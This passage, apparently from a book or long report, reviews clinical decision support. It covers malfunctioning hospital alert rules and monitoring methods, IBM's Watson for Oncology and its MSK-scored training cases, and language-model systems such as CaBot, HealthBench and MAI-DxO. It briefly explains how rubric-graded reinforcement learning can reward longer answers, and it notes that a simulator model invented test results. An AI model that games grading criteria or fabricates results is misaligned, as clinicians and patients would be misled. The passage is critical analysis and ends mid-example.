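| The rule misses a new brand that 15% of patients take | About 85 | Warning, usually within two weeks |
| A changed drug code affects only new patients | 100, falling by one a month | Warning after many months, or none |
| The alert displays the wrong advice | 100 | No warning |

The slow decline resembles the amiodarone case. Daily random variation is much larger than the month's loss. If the analyst regularly recalculates the average from recent data, the average falls along with the alert count. Growth in the number of patients could also hide the loss.

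A chart cannot detect a rule that was wrong from the start, because there is no period of correct operation to compare against. It also misses a rule that keeps firing at the same rate after medical advice has changed. Seasonal alerts need a different method, and rare ones are difficult to monitor. If an alert fires four times a day on average, the chart's lower limit is below zero, so a day with no alerts is still within the limits. In Oregon, the charts could be used for only 154 of the 226 alerts.

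False alarms are common. A healthy alert has about an even chance of being above or below its average on any day, so the chance that its last eight counts all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. With 200 healthy alerts, one or two will show this pattern on any given day.

Kassakian and colleagues report that the charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts they applied to (95%), and that 29% of all flagged alerts were ones Kassakian had picked out. These figures measure how well the charts agreed with Kassakian's judgment, not how well they detected malfunctions. Only three of the 62 flagged alerts had a confirmed malfunction, but another eight were unexplained, and the team did not investigate the 44 that he had considered normal.

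### What hospitals can do

In *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts and reminders*, Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) used a Delphi panel to seek expert consensus on how to prevent these malfunctions. In the first round, 28 experts narrowed 72 proposed practices to 47, and in the second, 25 experts rated how important and feasible each one was. The ratings show what experts recommend, but not whether hospitals that follow the advice have fewer malfunctions.

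Testing in the live system has the best evidence. Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included Brigham, started a monitoring program after it began moving to Epic. *The Value of Monitoring Clinical Decision Support Interventions* (Yoshida, Fei and colleagues, 2018) describes how each new or revised alert first ran silently for at least two weeks, recording when it would have fired. All 248 alerts had already passed formal tests, but the silent runs revealed a malfunction or a significant possible improvement in 92 (37%). One reminder would have fired for over 1,000 patients a day, many of them in emergency departments where it did not belong.

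The staff also read the records of randomly chosen patients for whom an alert had fired. If 5% of an alert's firings were wrong, the chance of finding 60 correct ones in a row would be .95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. Sixty correct firings therefore give about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. This check misses patients for whom the alert should have fired but did not.

After activation, the staff found problems in another 45 alerts (18%), nearly all caused by moving the alerts from the test system to the live one. They changed how they moved alerts and effectively eliminated these problems. Retesting every rule after each change elsewhere in the record system is harder. Wright and colleagues recommended retesting after major upgrades, but Kassakian and colleagues consider it impractical for the constant smaller changes and therefore favor continuous monitoring.

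Partners also used a program to monitor how often alerts fired. Over 11 months, it detected 128 changes in pattern. Engineers reviewed 97 of them, and five led to a repair, or about one for every 19 reviewed. The effort can be worthwhile, because the program caught an outage in an outside service that advised on radiology orders. Physicians might never have reported it, since they saw fewer interruptions and no error message.

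A named owner and a review date deal with faults that alert counts cannot explain. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic from the first half of 2023. In April there was a surge in one alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the infection. A panel of more than 30 experts was unfamiliar with the alert, and a technical group found no error in its logic. The surge coincided with the end of universal masking for COVID-19, but nobody had connected the two. An owner in infection control would have been well placed to do so, and the team recommended giving alerts owners in the clinical practices that use them.

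This is one case, and the Oregon flu alert shows that naming a person is not enough. The analyst responsible for that alert knew the job, but nobody took over while the analyst was on leave. A deputy or an automatic reminder would probably have prevented the failure.

A review date would prompt somebody to use an expiry label like the one in Arden Syntax, but there is even less evidence for review dates. Mayo requires a report within three months of a new alert's launch, which is too early to catch most changes in medicine. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, about two dozen clinicians completed 84 detailed reviews in two three-month rounds of a program called Clickbusters, according to Vanderbilt Health. The program shows that clinicians will review alerts when a hospital organizes the work, but it doesn't show how often an alert needs review. Reading a rule also catches only some faults.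 Any physician who read the lead rule for two-year-olds would have questioned its smoking condition, but would have had no reason to question drug code 40 in the other rule.

### Reviewing alerts with language models

Language models could reduce the work such reviews take. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT summaries of alert logic and asked for improvements. Clinicians then rated its 36 suggestions together with 29 from human experts. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2023) reports that nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. A quarter of ChatGPT's suggestions reached the top 20, compared with 38% of the experts', but the model could produce more with almost no extra effort. A model given only the logic might flag a smoking condition for toddlers, but to find the amiodarone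 fault it would also need the current drug codes or the firing counts.

*Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to summarize a year of users' comments on alerts at Vanderbilt. Such comments can expose a fault. In one case in the taxonomy, physicians kept overriding an insulin alert, noting that the patient had already received insulin, and the rule turned out to miss some earlier doses. But users can comment only on alerts that appear, so this method cannot find alerts that have stopped firing.

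More recent studies have tested language models for writing or replacing rules, not repairing them. The triage rules that Sivasothy and colleagues generated in 2026 would still need monitoring once a hospital connected them to its data. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model with access to reference documents, rather than a set of fixed alerts, checked for prescribing errors. The test covered 91 errors in 16 specialties. Pharmacists working with the model did better than pharmacists or the model alone, but reached only 61% accuracy. For errors that could cause serious harm, they were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists working alone. A model that reads drug names instead of internal codes could avoid the amiodarone fault, but it would still depend on the record system to send it the right data.

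## Watson for Oncology: training on one hospital's recommendations

IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals as an adviser on cancer treatment. Its recommendations were drawn from example cases that physicians at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) in New York, had worked through with IBM's engineers. Hospitals had no rule to inspect, unlike at Brigham, where an engineer could open the rule behind the failed amiodarone alert and find the old drug code.

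IBM's original Watson won the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by finding answers in large amounts of text. In 2012, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK) agreed to develop a version for cancer. Some customers assumed that this version also got its answers from text, and a physician at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that it was like "a worldwide consultation". *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a September 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, found that the treatment advice came entirely from MSK's physicians.

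### What came from text and what came from physicians

A user entered patient details such as tumor stage, earlier treatments and other illnesses. The program then sorted possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (yellow) and "not recommended" (red), and attached supporting articles.

| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Which facts about a patient matter | MSK physicians |
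| The color of each treatment | Training cases scored by MSK physicians |
| Supporting articles | A text search of the medical literature, part of which MSK had selected |
| The patient's details | Hospital staff, who often typed them in |

The studies found by the search could contradict the recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes saw the program recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. He normally used taxanes only after such spread, and the study attached to the recommendation was about patients whose cancer had spread there. The program could not show why it had recommended the drug.

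The program learned how to apply the physicians' choices to new patients. Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, infers from a technical appendix that the part that did this may have been a statistical classifier, which predicts the treatment from a list of the patient's features. He points out that people did the harder work of reading the records and deciding what to enter.

### Scoring the cases

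Andrew Seidman, one of MSK's lead trainers, described the training in Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*. For each case, the physicians and the program separately marked the possible treatments green, yellow or red, and the team compared the results. Most disagreements were between yellow and green. The team dreaded cases where one had marked a treatment green and the other red. Occasionally the physicians decided the program's answer was better than theirs.

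STAT's reporters watched three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the program for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what to recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the alternative was more chemotherapy with radiation. No randomized trial had settled the question, but the program required a color for each option, so the physicians assigned the colors themselves.

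Each color therefore recorded what MSK's physicians preferred, whether or not strong evidence supported it. The training did not use patients' outcomes, so the program never learned which treatments had kept people alive longer. Seidman called the hospital's influence an "unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomized trials. This is a reasonable defense of asking MSK for advice, but users also needed to know which recommendations were based on trials and which on experience.

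### The hours and the specialists

In 2016 the trade magazine MM&M reported that physicians and researchers had spent about 15,000 hours over three years training the system. They had loaded thousands of patient cases, nearly 500 journals and textbooks, and 12 million pages of literature. The magazine gives no source for the total.

Scoring the cases can account for only a small part of the 15,000 hours. Seidman estimated that each case took a physician five to seven minutes. Internal IBM slides from July 2017 gave the number of training cases for eight cancers, from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Even if all eight had 635 cases, one physician could have scored them in under 600 hours at seven minutes each. If the 15,000-hour figure is right, most of that time must have gone into other work, such as preparing literature, defining attributes, building software and working on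 cases that the team later dropped.

According to the same slides, only one or two physicians had trained the system for each type of cancer. In its earlier investigation, STAT had counted about two dozen physicians in all, or about two for each of the dozen cancers IBM planned to cover by the end of 2017. Pathfinder also relied on one expert's probabilities, but its builders disclosed this. The head of IBM's Watson Health division told STAT that the sheer amount of data removed any bias, although IBM later said she had meant Watson in general.

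### The internal slides

STAT obtained parts of two slide presentations that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the division's deputy chief health officer, had given in June and July 2017. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that Norden attributed the inaccurate advice largely to the training. The training cases were "synthetic", meaning MSK's physicians had invented the patients, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases were needed. Some of the recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which many American oncologists follow.

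In one example, the program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding and that physicians should not give it to such patients. MSK replied that it believed the recommendation came from system testing and had not been given to a real patient. The documents did not mention any harm to patients. But MSK's reply covers only this example, and according to the slides, both customers and IBM's own specialists had found unsafe recommendations.

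According to MSK, the developers started with historical patients in 2014, but IBM decided that synthetic cases were more suitable because standards of care changed so quickly that old records did not always reflect the newest treatment. A record also contained only the treatment that one patient had received, while physicians could score several options for a synthetic case.

These are good reasons to update the answers, but the invented patients may still not have resembled real ones. A physician who invents a lung cancer case has little reason to add active tuberculosis. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a real patient who had both. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have spread the tuberculosis and killed him, so the physicians treated the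 infection first.

Going back to real records would have made the patients more realistic but kept the hospital's preferences, because the same hospital had chosen the treatments in those records. Norden proposed either adding more cases that reflected MSK's practice or basing the recommendations on standard guidelines, adapted to each country, with MSK's approach labeled separately. The second option would have let users see where the hospital departed from the guidelines. IBM told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the past year, which included national guidelines for several cancers.

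### The agreement studies

Most published research on the product measured how often its advice agreed with the treatment that local physicians had chosen. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, found 26 such studies, with agreement ranging from 23% to 96%. The table gives some of their figures:

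| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreed with a green option | Agreed with a green or yellow option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Breast | 638 | 62% | 93% |
| China | Breast | 1,301 | 25% | 69% |
| China | Lung | 149 | 42% | 66% |
| South Korea | Colon | 656 | 49% | 66% |
| South Korea | Stomach | 322 | 73% | 87% |
| South Korea | Thyroid | 207 | 77% | 77% |
| China | Stomach | 42 | – | 12% |
| China | Ovary | 24 | – | 96% |

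*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies. Agreement was 82% if yellow options counted and 53% if only green ones did. Counting yellow options makes agreement easier to reach, especially when the program lists many of them. The studies also left out patients whom the program could not handle. Liu and colleagues excluded 33 of their 182 lung cancer patients for this reason. If those 33 count as failures, agreement drops from 66% to 54%.

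The Indian study, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018), produced the best-known agreement figure, 93%. Its authors included Norden and Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN. In 2016, the researchers ran Watson on patients whom a panel of cancer specialists had discussed between 2014 and 2016. At first, Watson's options matched the panel's recommendations in 73% of cases, or 46% if only green options counted. Because treatments had changed in the meantime, the panel then reconsidered the cases that didn't match, and agreement rose to 93%.

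An earlier version of the study had reported a rise in agreement to 90%. IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* presented this as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. That may be true of some cases, but Coiera noticed that the method could only raise the figure, because the panel reconsidered the roughly 170 disagreements and not the other 470 or so cases. The panel might now have chosen different treatments for some of those, which would have created new disagreements. When the team in Liu and colleagues' study reconsidered its disagreements with Watson in the same way, agreement did not change.

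In his slides, Norden wrote that the agreement studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) used a fairer design, closer to MYCIN's blinded evaluation. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, four oncologists compared Watson's recommendation with the treatment the patient had received, without knowing which was which. Of 313 pairs, 166 were identical. Across all 313 pairs, the panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 (24%) and the physician's in 47 (15%).

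IBM funded the study, so the result is unlikely to be biased against Watson. But the panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with its own hospital's practice, which favored the local physicians. The researchers excluded patients for whom the treatments Watson recommended were unavailable in Thailand, which favored Watson.

### Why agreement does not measure correctness

Suppose physicians choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients. A program that copies all their choices agrees with them 100% of the time and is right for 80 patients. A program that always chooses the best treatment agrees with them only 80% of the time. A program that copies their 20 mistakes and makes 20 more on other patients also agrees with them 80% of the time, but it is right for only 60 patients. A program with an 80% agreement rate could therefore be much better or much worse than the physicians.

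To find out which, researchers would have to track the patients' outcomes. In one Chinese study of stomach cancer that Wu and colleagues review, patients whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 months for the others. This does not show that following the advice prolonged their lives, because physicians often choose milder treatment for frail patients, who are also likely to die sooner. Testing for that effect would have required a trial that randomly assigned patients or hospitals to care with or without the program. In 2017 Seidman said that MSK was still thinking about how to design a trial of outcomes.

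### Local drugs and local practice

Much of the variation between countries came from differences in what physicians could prescribe. Liu and colleagues traced 41 of their 51 disagreements with Watson to two Chinese practices. Doctors at their hospital gave chemotherapy and radiation one after the other because they judged many patients too weak to have both at once, and they used two Chinese drugs, icotinib and Endostar, in place of foreign ones. If Watson had listed these options as green or yellow, agreement would have risen from 66% to 93%. Watson could have reached the higher figure by copying the hospital's practices, which would not show that its advice had improved.

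In South Korea, a change in payment rules lowered agreement between Watson and local physicians instead. According to Wu and colleagues, agreement on advanced colorectal cancer was 64% before the national insurance began to cover biologic drugs. It fell to 20% after physicians adopted the drugs, because Watson's recommendations still favored older chemotherapy. MSK's physicians in New York had no reason to notice this local change.

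Other disagreements were about evidence. At Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, physicians agreed with Watson in about a third of cases. They thought it gave too much weight to American studies, and the hospital decided not to buy Watson. IBM said hospitals could customize the system, but the manager of the Watson program at Bumrungrad said its oncologists saw little point in teaching Watson their own treatments and then having it recommend them back.

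### Bringing in new trials

A new article could appear in the text search without changing any treatment's color. To change a recommendation, the team had to add literature and revise the training cases. Mark Kris, MSK's lead trainer, told STAT that it had been "a struggle to update" the system. He gave the example of a conference presentation that changed treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer worldwide within a week, which was faster than Watson could change.

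Accounts of how long Watson for Oncology took to train and update vary by source. In The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, an IBM executive said in 2017 that the time needed to train the system on a new cancer had fallen from six to nine months to about 30 days. STAT reported that year that training on seven cancers had taken nearly six years, and that the work on bladder cancer took several months. Liu and colleagues wrote that IBM updated the system's information every one or two months, but Norden wrote in slides that it was slow to adapt to new research and guidelines.

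None of these figures measures the time from a particular trial to a changed recommendation. At Seidman's rate, one physician could have gone through all 635 lung cancer cases again in 53 to 74 hours, so the scoring itself should not have taken months. Deciding what the new evidence meant for each kind of patient and testing the revised program probably took longer.

### What became of the product

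By July 2018, IBM reported that 230 hospitals were using Watson for Oncology, which then covered 13 cancers. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, and connecting the program to their records cost extra. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in data. In 2014, Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein had already reported that physicians who tried an early version found data entry too slow and wanted to know how the program ranked treatments.

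Specialists often learned little from Watson. According to Norden's slides, a physician at Jupiter said that the hospital had bought the program for marketing and could not use it for most cases. Hospitals without specialists had more to gain. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no oncologists, physicians followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

The physicians who most needed MSK's expertise were also less able to recognize a bad recommendation. In an American study that Wu and colleagues review, breast cancer experts agreed with Watson's advice 81% of the time both before and after seeing it, while agreement among novices rose from 63% to 88%. The program could therefore pass on any mistakes to these physicians along with MSK's expertise.

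IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by mid-2021. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of the Watson Health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

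## Language models that learn from expert case discussions and physician-written criteria

Watson for Oncology depended on MSK's physicians to score its training cases. A large language model can answer medical questions without physicians scoring cases for it, because it gets most of its medical knowledge from its training text. Clinicians now do much of their work on these models after that training, when they supply examples of expert reasoning, correct the model's answers, and write the standards developers use to judge answers.

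### A century of case discussions

INTERNIST-1's developers used clinicopathological cases as a test in 1982. These cases are also worked examples, since each includes an expert's discussion of the possible diseases. The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published them since 1923. For *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) collected all 7,102 cases the journal had published up to February 2025.

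Ten physicians annotated about 100 cases, with 20 cases per physician and two physicians per case. They marked the separate events in each patient's course, such as three months of symptoms at home, and labeled test results as abnormal or explicitly normal. Normal results are worth marking because a physician has to look for them. For example, patients don't report that their lymph nodes are not swollen. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check a language model that annotated the remaining cases.

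Their diagnostic program, Dr. CaBot, uses the archive as follows:

1. It finds the two published cases whose descriptions are most similar to the new patient's.
2. It gives a general-purpose language model the experts' discussions of those two cases, with instructions to reproduce their style.
3. The model searches 1.6 million abstracts from 204 leading medical journals, making up to 25 searches.
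4. It writes a discussion of the new case with citations, which other software can turn into a narrated slide show.

The model imitates the two discussions while it works on one case and retains nothing from them afterwards. The "teaching" in the paper's title does not change the model's weights. The developers also revised their instructions after physicians commented on the program's answers to nine cases.

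### Results against physicians

Five internal medicine physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts (26%), whereas guessing would have been right about half the time. They usually mistook CaBot's text for the expert's. Buckley and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the physicians could not tell the two apart.

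The physicians also rated the texts for 22 of the pairs, and CaBot scored higher than the experts on overall quality, justification, citations and how engaging the text was. However, three of the five raters were residents, and a well-argued discussion can contain the wrong diagnosis.

A harder test used letters referring 72 patients to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research program, after their physicians had failed to find a diagnosis. CaBot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for this test.

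| Group of patients | Right category of disease | Specific disease or gene named |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) |
| 26 whose diagnosis the network had established | 16 (62%) | 13 (50%) |
| 26 whose letter did not mention the diagnosis | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |

The last row is a better guide to what the program can add than the 69% figure in the paper's abstract. For the 46 patients without an established diagnosis, the researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the network's leading hypothesis, which may itself be wrong. Some of the letters also named the disease that CaBot was supposed to find. Even so, a program that names the disease in eight of 26 such cases could be useful to patients who have already seen many specialists.

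It is unclear how much the expert discussions contributed. CaBot answered 81% of text questions drawn from the archive correctly, compared with 76% for o3, the OpenAI model it was built on. But CaBot also had the literature search, and it found the source of a medical claim 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 alone. The search may account for most of the improvement, and the discussions may mainly affect how the answers read.

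### Scoring an answer against physicians' criteria

Most questions people ask a chatbot about their health have no single right answer, unlike a diagnosis, which can be compared with the confirmed one. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each ending with a message that the model has to answer. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped build it. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for a good answer to each conversation. According to TechRound, there are 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

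A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, not counting penalties. In an invented example, a woman writes that her father has had pressure in his chest for 20 minutes and is sweating, and asks whether it could be indigestion. Three models answer:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
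|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warns her not to let him drive | +4 | No | Yes | No |
| Is short enough to read in an emergency | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Suggests trying an antacid first | −8 | No | Yes | No |
| **Score (out of 22 points)** | | **18/22 = .82** | **11/22 = .50** | **13/22 = .59** |

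Answer C is only "Call an ambulance now." It might be as likely as answer A to save the father's life, but it scores much lower. Checklists tend to favor answers that mention more, which matters when comparing language models with physicians, who often write briefly.

The criteria can also miss a dangerous mistake. If answer A had recommended ten times the right dose of aspirin, it would still score .82, because no criterion mentions the dose. Omissions from INTERNIST-1's profiles caused similar harm.

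The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians matched each other. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for one more physician grader, but this agreement doesn't show that its grades are correct. Physicians disagree about what good advice is, as MYCIN's evaluators did, and the model may share their mistakes.

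### Scores and successors

Figures that OpenAI published in 2025 show how quickly scores rose:

| Model | All conversations | 1,000 hardest conversations | Criteria validated by at least two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

Even GPT-4o did well on the criteria a second physician had validated, so most of the difference between the models comes from the other criteria. A higher score on those may partly reflect closer agreement with one physician's preferences.

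Average scores also hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores on *HealthBench* fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

In the first comparison, which used models from September 2024, physicians could improve a model's answer by editing it, but the answers they wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark that uses clinicians' own conversations with a chatbot, makes the comparison fairer. Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave specialists in the relevant field unlimited time and web access, but the best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, still outscored them. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians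 reviewed every example, so the criteria depend less on one person's view. However, OpenAI developed both the benchmark and the best system, and it has since released newer models.

### From grading to training

Developers can also use the same criteria to train a model. In reinforcement learning, they have the model write several answers to the same question, score each one, and adjust the weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In the chest pain example, training would favor answer A over answers B and C. Over thousands of conversations, the model's answers would move toward what the physicians wanted, even though nobody had written ideal answers for it to copy.

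This approach uses clinicians' time more efficiently than Watson did, because a physician writes the criteria once and the grader can apply them to any number of answers. But training also magnifies any flaws in the criteria. A model that earns points for each item it mentions may learn to write longer answers, and training won't discourage a wrong aspirin dose if the criteria don't penalize it. Developers also need to test the model on separate conversations, because a high score on the training criteria may not carry over to other questions.

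### Microsoft's simulated panel

Physicians helped design the procedure that MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, uses to reach a diagnosis, rather than marking its answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version in which one language model plays five physicians. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

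The researchers tested the system on 304 consecutive clinicopathological cases from 2017 to 2025, turned into simulated consultations. It starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A second language model, which has the full case, answers the questions and reports test results. A third grades the final diagnosis.

In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

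*Science* published the full study in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The emergency cases are more relevant to everyday care than the journal cases, because the journal selects difficult cases that generalists would normally refer to specialists. The study did not include specialists. In the 2025 version, none of the journal patients was healthy, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

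When someone in the simulation requested a test that the published case did not mention, the second model made up a plausible result. In one case that Nori and colleagues print, it invented both the biopsy and the bone X-ray results that pointed to a rare disease. The model had access to the correct diagnosis, so its results could have revealed the answer. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

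### What the physicians contributed to MAI-DxO

In the 2025 version, physicians and language models divided the work like this:

| Part of the study | From physicians | From language models |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Advice on its design | The possible diseases, their ranking and the choice of tests |
| Simulated patient | Rules for what each request may reveal | The replies, including invented results |
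| Grading | A five-level scale for how close a diagnosis is | The grade for each diagnosis |
| Correct answers | The published cases | – |

In MAI-DxO, physicians helped with the diagnostic strategy and the language model supplied the medical facts. Nori and colleagues describe no stage at which physicians entered facts about particular diseases. For NEOMYCIN, specialists had to supply both the facts and the strategy.

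The team needed the physicians' grading scale because two correct diagnoses can differ in wording or detail. An answer counted as correct if any errors in it would leave the patient's care largely unchanged. When the team's physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the automatic grader on five.

The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most. With o3, the strongest model, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, but the average cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735. Most of the system's diagnostic ability therefore came from the underlying model, and with o3 the panel mainly reduced the cost of testing.

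### Is the bottleneck gone?

Eric Horvitz, one of the researchers, had worked on Pathfinder in the 1980s. Nori and colleagues say that such systems failed to spread largely because developers had to get detailed probabilities from experts. MAI-DxO ranks diseases across all of medicine without anyone having to supply probabilities. This is strong evidence that Feigenbaum's bottleneck no longer limits how many medical facts a system can hold. INTERNIST-1's developers had to leave out journal cases that its profiles did not cover, whereas Microsoft could use every case in the series.

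A model that can diagnose a case from the complete record may still fail to ask for the right evidence. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases, chosen because it could diagnose them from the complete record. When it had to request facts one at a time, it was right in 33% of cases after three requests and 53% after twelve. It then saw the complete record, without the diagnosis, and picked out the most useful facts. Given only the best three, it was right in 74% of cases.

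Part of this gap is unavoidable, because nobody can know which test will be informative before seeing the result. Ling also did not test physicians on the same task. But some of the mistakes were due to inefficiency, since a quarter of the model's requests were for information it already had. Giving it a list of possible requests did not help. Knowing what to do next is part of clinical expertise, and it may be harder to learn from text because published cases usually leave out the questions that led nowhere. Microsoft's panel is one attempt to supply this skill, and another is Doctor-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model which questions are most useful.

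Clinicians are also still needed to judge answers, and HealthBench involved about ten times as many physicians as STAT counted in the training of Watson for Oncology. Their work has shifted from stating facts to recognizing good and bad answers, which suits experts better, as it did with ripple-down rules. But writing criteria brings back some of the old difficulty, because a physician has to anticipate everything an answer should or should not contain.

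Some clinical knowledge is missing from both the training text and the criteria. For example, a general benchmark cannot specify which antibiotic one hospital's committee prefers this year. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, a researcher named Shah praises the physician-written criteria but notes that HealthBench focuses on situations outside health systems. A hospital that wants to test a model on its wards will need its own clinicians to write cases.

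### Keeping the criteria current

Criteria go out of date, as rules do. At the rate found in the Spanish study of guidelines, roughly 2,400 of HealthBench's criteria would need revision each year, though the true number is probably much lower because many criteria concern clarity or tone. Somebody would have to read them all to find the ones that depend on current medicine. OpenAI can replace the benchmark with a newer one, as it partly did with HealthBench Professional, but this does not correct the old criteria for developers who still use them.

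An outdated criterion does more harm in training than in testing, where it lowers the score of a model that gives the newer advice. Training with it pushes the model back toward the old advice, and correcting the criterion afterwards does not undo the change to the weights. The developers have to train the model again and check that its advice has changed. Training text that predates a guideline revision can cause the same problem even when no criteria are used, and researchers have tested this separately.

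### Tracing a mistake

When MYCIN named the wrong organism, TEIRESIAS could display the rule that caused the error. With a system like CaBot, an engineer can check only part of the process this way. If CaBot recommends a drug that is unsafe in kidney failure, the engineer can read the two example discussions and the abstracts it retrieved, then run the case again without them. If the recommendation disappears, one of those documents probably caused it, and the engineer can remove or replace that document.

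If the recommendation remains, it probably comes from the model's weights, where there is no entry to correct. The engineer can ask the model for its reasons, but its explanation may be no more reliable than an expert's. To change the recommendation, the engineer can add an instruction about kidney failure, give the model a current guideline to consult, or have the developers retrain it on corrected examples. Any of these may also change answers about other patients, so the engineer has to rerun a library of old cases, as MYCIN's team did.

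A new version of the underlying model requires the same check on a larger scale. Nori and colleagues present MAI-DxO's ability to work with models from many companies as an advantage, so a hospital does not have to rebuild the system for each release. But changing the model replaces all the system's medical knowledge at once, without a list of what changed. The hospital can discover a new mistake only if its test cases include a patient affected by it.

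## Knowledge graphs and disease profiles drafted by language models and checked by clinicians

Some developers keep a system's medical facts in a knowledge graph outside the language model, so the facts stay the same when a hospital changes the model. Each fact, called a triple, links two concepts by a relation, such as a drug joined to a disease by "treats". A clinician can correct or delete one triple without changing the rest. In a hybrid system, a language model drafts the triples, clinicians check them, and the model uses the approved graph to answer questions.

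### One fact from source to answer

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza*, describe such a system. Chinese patent medicines are ready-made preparations of traditional Chinese medicine. Doctors choose among them partly by syndrome, a pattern of symptoms and signs that includes the look of the tongue. One fact in the graph links a syndrome called "wind-heat invading the exterior" to a medicine called Xiao'er Jinqiao Granules. With the wording and labels invented, the fact gets from a publication to an answer like this:

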